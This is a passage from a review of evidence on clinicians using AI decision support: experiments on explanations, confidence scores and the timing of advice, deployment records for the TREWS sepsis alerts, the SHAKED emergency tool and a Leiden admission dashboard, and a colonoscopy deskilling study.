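When a trial randomises individual cases, so that each clinician has the model's help on only some of them, months of using the model may also change how the clinician handles the unassisted cases, for instance through deskilling. Those cases then no longer show how the clinician would perform without the model. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping access to the model at different times for different clinicians, and comparing them with colleagues who always or never have it. Such a trial could measure habituation, but it would need many more clinicians and much more time than a vignette study that takes an afternoon.

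## Experiments on explanations, confidence displays and prompts to check

Developers have tried to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by adding explanations, confidence scores and prompts to decide before seeing the model's advice. A good aid helps people tell right advice from wrong. Because most advice is right, a bad aid that makes people more likely to accept any advice can still raise average accuracy.

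In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs both with and without help from a model that was right about 10 of them. Some people saw only the model's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

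| Shown to lay participants | Change in accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text from an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's text led to the highest overall accuracy, but it also reduced accuracy the most when the model was wrong. If the model had been wrong half the time and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have fallen by 3.9 points with the text and by 3.0 with the prediction alone. The text mainly made people more willing to agree with the model. An experiment on explanations therefore needs to include wrong advice and report those results separately.

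### How common explanations work

A variable-importance list ranks a patient's measurements by how much each contributed to the score. One common method, SHAP, adds the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose a sepsis model gives the average patient a 5% risk. One patient's lactate alone would raise that to 15%, their blood pressure alone to 10%, and both together to 40%.

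Lactate: average of (15 − 5) and (40 − 10) = 20 points

Blood pressure: average of (10 − 5) and (40 − 15) = 15 points

The contributions add up to the full 35-point rise, but 20 of those points arise only when high lactate and low blood pressure occur together, and the method splits them equally between the two. A physician who reads "lactate: 20 points" might think that the risk would have been 20% with an average lactate, when it would have been 10%. The list can also look sensible when the score is wrong. A patient who is bleeding heavily may also have high lactate and low blood pressure, so the same list would appear beside a false sepsis alert.

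LIME, another common method, makes slightly altered copies of the patient's data and fits a simple model to the scores the AI gives them. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis study in which 78% of physicians' ratings of LIME's explanations were favourable, although the researchers found the explanations inconsistent.

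A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output, but it doesn't show what the model responded to there. If the bottom of a lung is coloured, the model could have responded to pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or a fold of skin.

Software can also retrieve similar past cases. In the dermatology experiment, it retrieved only images with the same label as the model's prediction, so someone looking at a mole that the model had mistaken for melanoma would see several similar melanomas and no moles. Cabitza (2024) describes a design that shows similar cases for each possible answer without recommending an answer, so the clinician has to compare them.

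LLM text can be persuasive for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues had an LLM explain a separate model's predictions, so when a prediction was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer. For one unusual but harmless mole, the LLM cited the uneven shape as a sign of melanoma. It rarely invented features but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong prediction

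Clinicians' medical knowledge may not be enough for them to judge an AI's explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician received nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

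The clinicians first diagnosed two cases without help, with a baseline accuracy of about 73%. They then saw predictions from standard models and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations on the images, while 231 saw only the predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from the baseline when they had the standard model and its explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were biased, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. Most of the 4.4-point gain may have come from the predictions, since clinicians at baseline had neither the model nor the explanations.

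AuntMinnieEurope reported that about two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A clinician unaware of this has little reason to treat a strangely placed patch of colour as a warning. Training might help, but the study did not test it.

Other imaging experiments have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heat map was added. The last 0.8-point gain could be due to chance, or to the surgeons having had more practice by then.

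By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013), and that experience made no clear difference to the benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system of this type, which gives its reasons in text and marks the relevant region of the image. These explanations may have helped more than a heat map did because a dermatologist told that a particular border is irregular can look at that border, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

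Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. The task was much harder than telling melanoma from a mole, and without help the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 25.8 points with predictions alone and by 17.7 points with both predictions and LLM text. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant. The text brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a specialist.

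Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient to the model's errors, but the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. If they would have been right in 11.5% of the cases without the model, following every wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. The comparison with medical students is better evidence that experience helped. Students did the same task and deferred more to wrong advice, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

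### Reasoning text from language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with diagnostic advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice, so the errors were more realistic than planted ones.

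| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right* | Gave it when it was wrong* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top one | 2.5 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

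*Right diagnoses with a correct explanation, and wrong diagnoses with an incorrect one.

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 about as often with the full reasoning (30.4%) as with almost no explanation (30.6%). These figures, from the last column, do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

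Part of the advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 made four errors in this format and five in the plain one. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats, the reasoning text had no significant effect. They point out that this excluded the cases where the advice could make the most difference. A separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured the reasoning text. But with only four or five wrong diagnoses in each of these formats, the experiment provides little evidence about how well radiologists detect errors.

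Radiologists also gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 94.0% of cases where its diagnosis was right but its reasoning was wrong, so the quality of the reasoning made little difference to them. They may have already known the answer, or checked the conclusion without examining the reasoning.

With the ranked list, radiologists usually followed the top suggestion when it was wrong, even though the right answer was lower on the list in three of those seven cases. This result is more surprising, because medical students learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and a list should help with that. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage people from thinking of others. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but it doesn't explain why they passed over correct diagnoses that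 were listed.

### Confidence scores and similar past cases

A confidence score indicates how likely a particular prediction is to be right. People often find probabilities hard to use, so some researchers instead show how accurate the model has been on similar past cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two displays in an experiment with 272 participants.

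The participants were US adults from an online panel and were not recruited as clinicians. They judged whether people in a government survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 paid decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The model was right in 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
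| Prediction, and a statement that the model is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the model. Both also scored slightly above the model's own 80%, which people using AI seldom do. Knowing the overall accuracy helped much less, presumably because the same 80% appeared beside every prediction, so people couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

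The researchers had chosen the model's eight errors so that both displays gave a suitably low figure for four of them and a misleadingly high figure for the other four. People who saw either display were less likely to follow the low-figure errors than people who saw only the prediction, but more likely to follow the high-figure ones. A confidence display can therefore increase over-reliance when the model is wrong but the displayed confidence is high.

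*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by most of the same researchers, recommends similar-case displays for physicians based on this experiment and describes them as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support such a strong claim. People who saw similar cases followed the AI's confident errors slightly less often than people who saw the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups followed these errors more often than people who saw neither display.

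The idea still deserves a test in hospitals. "Right in 33 of the last 40 patients like this one" is easy to understand, and AI specialists could calculate it from local records. They would have to define which patients count as similar, and clinicians could tell them whether the definition makes medical sense. For unusual patients, there may be too few past cases for a reliable figure.

### A warning light for physicians

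Qazi and colleagues have tested confidence signals on physicians. Their 2025 trial found that errors in ChatGPT's advice misled even physicians with AI training. In the 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. Three LLMs from different families had rated each recommendation, and the light showed their average rating. The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

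This is among the best evidence that an aid can protect physicians from an LLM's errors, but it does not show which signal worked. In the income experiment, a statement of overall accuracy had little effect, so the case-by-case rating seems the likelier cause. The score also averages over sound and flawed recommendations. If the signals did not affect scores on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. But the signals could also have made physicians doubt good advice, lowering scores on the sound cases, in which case the gain on the flawed cases was larger.

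The light would probably be less useful in practice, because fewer recommendations would be wrong. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Among 100 recommendations | 50 are wrong, as in the trial | 10 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a red light | 40 | 8 |
| Right, with a red light | 5 | 9 |
| Share of red lights that are correct | 89% | 47% |

In the second column, most red lights are false alarms, and physicians might start to ignore them as they do many sepsis alerts. The lights would still be informative, since only about 2% of recommendations without a red light would be wrong.

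Other LLMs may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. Different LLMs are trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistake about a rare disease, and all three could then approve the same error. A hospital could test the light for this on recommendations that its physicians had already found to be wrong.

A model's confidence can also determine who reads a case. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians with a model that looks for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The model was often more accurate on X-rays that physicians were unsure about, and physicians were more accurate when the model's confidence was low. The best strategy had the model read every X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to a physician. This outperformed either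 alone. Under this strategy, physicians would never see advice that might mislead them, but nobody would check the model's confident errors.

### Whether to show the advice first

Asking clinicians to decide before they see a model's advice is an appealing way to reduce over-reliance because it needs no new algorithm. In their dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues randomised whether participants saw the advice before or after making their own decision. When the advice came first, both lay people and physicians did worse on cases where it was wrong. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred most strongly when they saw LLM text before making their own judgement.

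Deciding first has a drawback, however. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, cite experiments in which delaying the advice, or asking for a provisional answer first, made people less likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. This evidence suggests that changing the order affects how much clinicians rely on advice more than how well they judge it.

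In an emergency, clinicians may also not have time to make a provisional decision. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians from six US health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI, with a display that organised the patient's information, or with the same display and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made some recommendations wrong.

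Clinicians made more correct decisions when the AI displayed both information and a recommendation than when they worked without AI. Information alone brought no clear improvement, but results with the two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation was essential. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view from the incoming information, so they could use it as a check without having to record their own answer first. This timing is harder to arrange in a real resuscitation, where information keeps changing and no one can predict when the clinician will be ready for a second opinion. Some participants liked being able to check their decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance or might bias them.

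### How clinicians use an explanation

Accuracy figures do not show how clinicians use an explanation as they reason. Gambetti and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while using a tool that recommended sepsis treatments. The tool used SHAP to show which variables had influenced each recommendation.

Some clinicians ignored the recommendations and some relied on them. Others considered them alongside their own assessment, or accepted some parts and rejected others. Those who found the tool most useful treated it as additional evidence. A simple count of accepted and rejected advice would misclassify a physician who agreed to give a drug but chose a smaller dose.

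The explanations made the tool seem more useful. But *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that current explanations have a limited effect on reliance.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, a newer tool that lets clinicians investigate a prediction. They had developed it over six years with kidney specialists and obstetricians. AICare plots the patient's risk over time and lists the most influential measurements. Clinicians can select a measurement to see its history or compare it with other patients' values. An LLM also writes a summary and recommendation.

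Sixteen clinicians worked on cases with and without AICare. With it, they reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy was about the same. The added confidence may not be a benefit, because a clinician who is wrong just as often but feels surer may be less likely to ask a colleague. The study was also too small to rule out a modest change in accuracy in either direction.

Senior clinicians explored the data more than junior clinicians and took slightly longer, often looking for evidence against the model's reasoning. Junior clinicians used the display mainly to organise their analysis. Zhu and colleagues think the display gave each group suitable support. But beginners followed wrong advice most often in the mammography experiment, and a tool that lets people check its predictions protects only those who check them. Supervisors could ask junior staff to open the measurements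 behind a prediction before acting on it.

### The dispute over explainability

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues criticised the demand for explainable AI in medicine. They argued that current explanations cannot justify a model's decision about an individual patient, and that hospitals should put more weight on thorough validation. An explanation such as a heat map is a simplified account of the model's calculation. A clinician usually cannot tell whether that account is accurate for a given patient, and may fill the gaps with whatever makes medical sense. Physicians already prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms are not fully understood, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

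Ghassemi also worked on the dermatology experiments, which support part of this criticism. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) goes further and states that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Validation cannot replace every use of an explanation, though, because it shows how often a model is right across many patients, and a physician has to decide about one. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* reports that clinicians mostly ask for explanations of individual predictions. Many hospitals also do too little validation for their clinicians to depend on it.

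Explanations can also reveal a flaw that a test on past records would miss, as they did with the pneumonia model and asthma. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Priests visit dying patients, so the pattern would make the model more accurate on past records. If the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could become wrong even though the patients were just as ill as before.

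Researchers found the priest problem by studying the model closely. AI specialists and clinicians can do the same before launch, when they have time to compare many patients and ask why a variable matters. A physician who sees one patient's list during a shift is much less likely to notice such a problem. The example therefore supports using explanations during development more than at the bedside.

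Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, screened 5,850 articles and found 45 relevant studies. Thirteen of them measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Explanations can therefore help, but not consistently enough to be treated as a safeguard. The count gives small and large studies equal weight, and a small study that found no difference may have missed a real one.

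The results for trust were just as mixed. Among ten studies of clinicians' attitudes, explanations raised trust or similar attitudes in four, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. Jackson and colleagues note that lower trust can be a good result, because in some of these studies trust fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice.

The explanation clinicians trust most may not be the one that best helps them detect errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists described their experience with three kinds of explanation for cancer staging. They most trusted the one that resembled clinical reasoning most closely. An explanation of individual features let them check particular lesions and exposed local errors, though it did not explain the staging well. The third, an abstract display, was unpopular and hard to interpret, but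 it reduced radiologists' confidence when they detected errors in the system's overall logic. A developer who chose an explanation based only on radiologists' trust would not learn whether it helped them catch mistakes.

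## Records from deployed systems: when clinicians answer, ignore or abandon them

In most of these experiments, clinicians looked at the model's output because the researchers showed it to them. At work they can dismiss an alert, leave it unanswered for hours or never open the tool. Hospital software logs much of this behaviour, usually recording the time and the clinician's answer but not the reason.

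### How clinicians answered a sepsis alert

Users of the TREWS sepsis system told Henry and colleagues in interviews that they trusted it partly because they had watched how it behaved. In a separate study of far more people, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, Henry, Adams and colleagues used the system's logs to examine what clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals did with its alerts between April 2018 and March 2020.

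TREWS alerts clinicians without interrupting them, by putting an icon beside the patient's name in a list they already use. Clicking the icon opens a page that shows the reasons for the alert and the state of the patient's treatment. On that page, a physician or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) records whether the patient currently has sepsis. A nurse can check the patient first and pass the alert on.

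The system screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them, or about 13 patients a day at each hospital. Clinicians eventually answered 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they answered.

An 89% response rate is unusually high. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. But response rates can depend heavily on what a hospital counts. The TREWS figure counts each flagged visit once, no matter how late the clinician responded. If another system alerts eight times about one patient and the physician responds once, the response rate is 100% per patient but 12.5% per alert.

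A high response rate also does not mean that clinicians agreed with the model, since a dismissal counts as a response. Henry and colleagues later applied a definition of sepsis to the same records, so the clinicians' responses can be compared with what the records showed afterwards. The figures in the bottom row are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Clinician's answer | Sepsis by the later criteria | No sepsis by the later criteria |
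|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

About 27% of the patients with an answered alert had sepsis by these criteria. The share was 51% among confirmed alerts and about 12% among dismissed ones, so the clinicians' judgement added a lot of information to the model's alerts. These figures probably overstate the clinicians' accuracy a little, because the orders that follow a confirmation make the patient more likely to meet the criteria.

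Nearly half of the confirmations were for patients who never met the criteria. Some of these patients may have received antibiotics they did not need, while others may have had sepsis that early treatment stopped. The researchers had no measure of unnecessary prescribing.

Some dismissals in the left-hand column were also correct when the clinician entered them, because the patient developed sepsis only later. To find likely mistakes, the researchers looked at 2,463 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, whose alert was answered within three hours, and who then received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed the alerts for 712 of these patients, or 29%.

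### Which alerts clinicians missed or dismissed

Whether an alert got a prompt answer depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Henry and colleagues found that emergency department staff were 1.22 times as likely as ward staff to answer within three hours, after adjustment for other factors. The ratio was the same for clinicians who had recently answered another TREWS alert. If 70% of the comparison group answered in time, a ratio of 1.22 would mean that about 85% of the other group did.

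Familiarity may explain the effect of recent use, but clinicians who already liked the system would also have used it more. The researchers suggest letting staff practise with TREWS in simulations. That would help if unfamiliarity is the obstacle, but less so if staff have tried the system and found it unhelpful.

Workload also seems to have affected how clinicians responded. They answered promptly more often on the morning shift, and less often when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Clinicians on evening and night shifts were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who did have sepsis. They may have had less time to examine the patient, or may have found that dismissing an alert was quicker than completing the page.

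Wrong dismissals were also more common for patients who were younger, lacked the usual symptoms of sepsis, or were severely ill overall. Alerts can help most in these cases, since a physician is likely to suspect typical sepsis anyway. But the model may also be wrong more often about unusual patients, which would make some extra scepticism reasonable. AI specialists could check this by calculating the positive predictive value separately for patients with and without typical symptoms. If it is similar in both groups, clinicians have good reason to take alerts about unusual patients more seriously.

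### Whether prompt answers saved lives

Among patients with sepsis, the adjusted median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for those whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours than for the others. The others included patients whose clinicians had dismissed the alert, so the gap may only reflect which patients clinicians already suspected of having sepsis, as with the nurses' answers in San Diego, rather than any effect of the alert.

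In a companion study, Adams and colleagues examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies that about 14.3% of patients died when the alert was confirmed in that time, compared with 17.6% when it was not.

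A difference of this size could arise even if prompt confirmation helped nobody. Suppose TREWS flags 100 patients with typical sepsis, of whom 10% will die, and 100 whose sepsis is hard to recognise because of another serious illness, of whom 20% will die. Clinicians confirm more of the typical cases, but their response changes no outcomes.

| | Typical sepsis | Sepsis with another serious illness | Both groups |
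|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 40 patients, 8 deaths | 120 patients, 16 deaths (13.3%) |
| Not confirmed promptly | 20 patients, 2 deaths | 60 patients, 12 deaths | 80 patients, 14 deaths (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower in the first row because that row contains more patients who were likely to survive. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, which removes some of this problem, but they could not adjust for everything a physician saw at the bedside. Staff on a crowded ward may also be late in answering alerts and in everything else, in which case the late answer is a sign of poor care and not its cause.

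The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look worst. They answered alerts more promptly for patients over 70, and older patients are more likely to die of sepsis. The true effect may therefore be larger or smaller than 3.3 points, or zero.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but nobody randomised the patients or the clinicians' responses. A better comparison would count every patient with sepsis, including those whose alerts clinicians ignored. TREWS started at the five hospitals on different dates between April 2018 and May 2019, so researchers could compare hospitals that already had it with those that didn't yet have it. Ideally, independent researchers would make this comparison, because Johns Hopkins and some of the system's developers receive income from the company that licenses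 it.

### An accurate tool that physicians stopped opening

SHAKED is a decision support system for emergency departments that combines several LLMs. *Nature Medicine* published an evaluation of it in 2026. The figures here come from a summary of that evaluation, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), written by a physician who runs a health-AI company.

Over four weeks, 1,138 patients went through two parallel emergency units, only one of which had SHAKED. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30%. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

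The safety results are encouraging but limited. One inappropriate output in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Rare harm would also be hard to detect in a study of this size, particularly when physicians did not open the tool for many patients.

Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open SHAKED by 28%. If 68% opened it at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at that rate, 36% would open it after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, which is plausible, but the work also changes during a shift. A physician may start by assessing new patients and end by following up on test results and handing patients over, tasks for which a tool that suggests the next step is less useful.

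Tiredness during a shift also does not explain why use fell over the four weeks, unless shifts became longer or busier. Physicians may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or they may have learned which tasks it helped with, which would be a good outcome. They had about three times the odds of using SHAKED for a radiology consultation, which suggests they were choosing when to open it. Yesil thinks they saved it for complex decisions, although the software might simply have made radiology consultations quicker.

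A 99% approval rating gives physicians little reason to keep using a tool, because a suggestion can be appropriate and still repeat what the physician had already decided. To measure usefulness, the reviewers would also need to know how often a suggestion changed a decision for the better.

Low use also makes the comparison between the units harder to interpret. If physicians had opened SHAKED for half of their patients and saved 19 minutes each time, the average saving across the unit would have been about 9.5 minutes. That average reflects the hospital's benefit from buying the tool, but it understates how much time the tool can save a physician who uses it.

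### A dashboard with nothing to do next

Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave its emergency staff a dashboard that estimated each patient's probability of needing admission. It updated the estimate every five minutes, starting soon after the patient arrived. The project team had consulted physicians, nurses and specialists in three focus groups, asked 22 people what training staff would need, and promoted the tool with presentations, posters and hands-on help.

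After four months, 25 staff answered a survey. About half said they rarely used the dashboard, and 17% had never used it. These figures rely on memory rather than usage logs, and people who never opened the dashboard may have been less likely to answer, so actual use could have been even lower. The model remained accurate and well calibrated.

Staff had to open the dashboard separately from the patient record at the start of each shift. A high predicted probability of admission did not reserve a bed or start a transfer. Nurses could see that a patient would probably need a bed but had no authority to admit anyone. Physicians had that authority but often waited for test results or a specialist's agreement. Receiving wards were also short of space.

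The clinicians consulted during the design did not want additional decision rules, so at their request the team displayed the probabilities without recommending any action. Involving clinicians early is generally good advice, but they, like developers, can be wrong about what clinicians will use. A pilot on a few shifts might have revealed the problem before the department trained everyone.

Using the dashboard also made staff less convinced that a live dashboard could support their work, and less worried that AI would replace them. They also attached less importance to knowing which factors drove the predictions. Knowing why a patient will probably need a bed is of little use to a nurse when no bed is available.

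### Fitting a tool into a shift

The three systems differed in how much effort they required and in what happened after someone looked at the output.

| System | Where clinicians find it | What they can do next | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Icon in the patient list | Record a judgement and review sepsis treatment | An answer for 89% of flagged visits |
| SHAKED | Software that the physician chooses to open | Consider its suggestions | Fell from 68% to 30% |
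| Leiden dashboard | Separate web page, opened each shift | Nothing specified | About half of respondents rarely used it |

The systems in the table differ in purpose, accuracy and how their use was measured, so the table cannot show which feature explains the differences in use. It is still consistent with other evidence about extra steps. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes software that suggested text as physicians wrote imaging orders and almost eliminated unstructured orders. The software helped with a task the physicians already had to do. But only 8 of the review's 20 studies tested their tools in live or prospective settings, so evidence of this type is scarce.

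*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, reports better results from tools built into clinical work than from tools that only issue passive alerts. In one of its examples, a model identified seriously ill patients and the hospital prompted clinicians to discuss the care those patients would want. Documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The prompt specified an action that clinicians could take without waiting for a bed or another department.

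TREWS does not fit neatly into that contrast, because clinicians answered nearly all of its alerts even though its icon is about as passive as an alert can be. Whether an alert reaches someone who can act on it at that moment probably matters more than whether it interrupts them. In Leiden, an early prediction might have been more useful to a bed coordinator with the authority to reserve beds, but the hospital had no such post at the time.

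Attaching an action to a prediction also makes errors more harmful. If a high admission probability reserves a bed, a false alarm leaves it empty while another patient waits. If a sepsis alert opens a prefilled antibiotic order, a tired physician may sign it without examining the patient. It is therefore safer to attach actions that take little effort and are easy to undo, such as a repeat measurement or a provisional bed request, and to leave the treatment decision to the physician.

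Clinicians may need the most help when they are busiest, which is also when they have the least time to open a tool or examine a patient carefully. Raising the alert threshold at night would reduce the work but miss more patients. For Sepsis Watch, Duke instead had a nurse read the scores and telephone the physician, which costs more but doesn't depend on a busy physician noticing an icon.

Hospitals that track these figures should be careful about turning them into targets. About three in four patients flagged by TREWS did not have sepsis by the later criteria, so clinicians who confirmed every alert would usually have been wrong. Hospitals could reasonably set a target for prompt answers, but a target for agreement would reward automation bias. Asking clinicians for a short reason with each dismissal would also be useful, because AI specialists could then separate alerts that came after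 treatment had started from those the physician considered wrong, and fix each problem differently.

### Whether skills decline when clinicians use AI regularly

Deskilling is difficult to measure because hospitals rarely switch a tool off once staff are using it, but a Polish trial of AI in colonoscopy created an opportunity to measure it. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

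Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. For a trial, the software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before the introduction with those from AI-free days in the following three months. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

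| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived (795) | After AI arrived (648) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Median age | 62 | 59 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If that was a real decline in performance, endoscopists missed every adenoma in about one more patient for every 17 they examined. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of almost half.

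Differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Differences in the reason for the colonoscopy are harder to adjust for, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods.

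Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that it is unclear how patients entered the later group and whether the trial had randomised all of them. The study also did not report withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. If endoscopists hurried more in the second period, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so any other change that winter, during the pandemic, could also have contributed.

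Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Endoscopists with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have become less vigilant because they were used to the software pointing things out. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most endoscopists, and described it as a change in behaviour. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. If that habit continued on AI-free days, it could explain the fall. The distinction matters because a reminder might restore attention, while a lost skill would need retraining.

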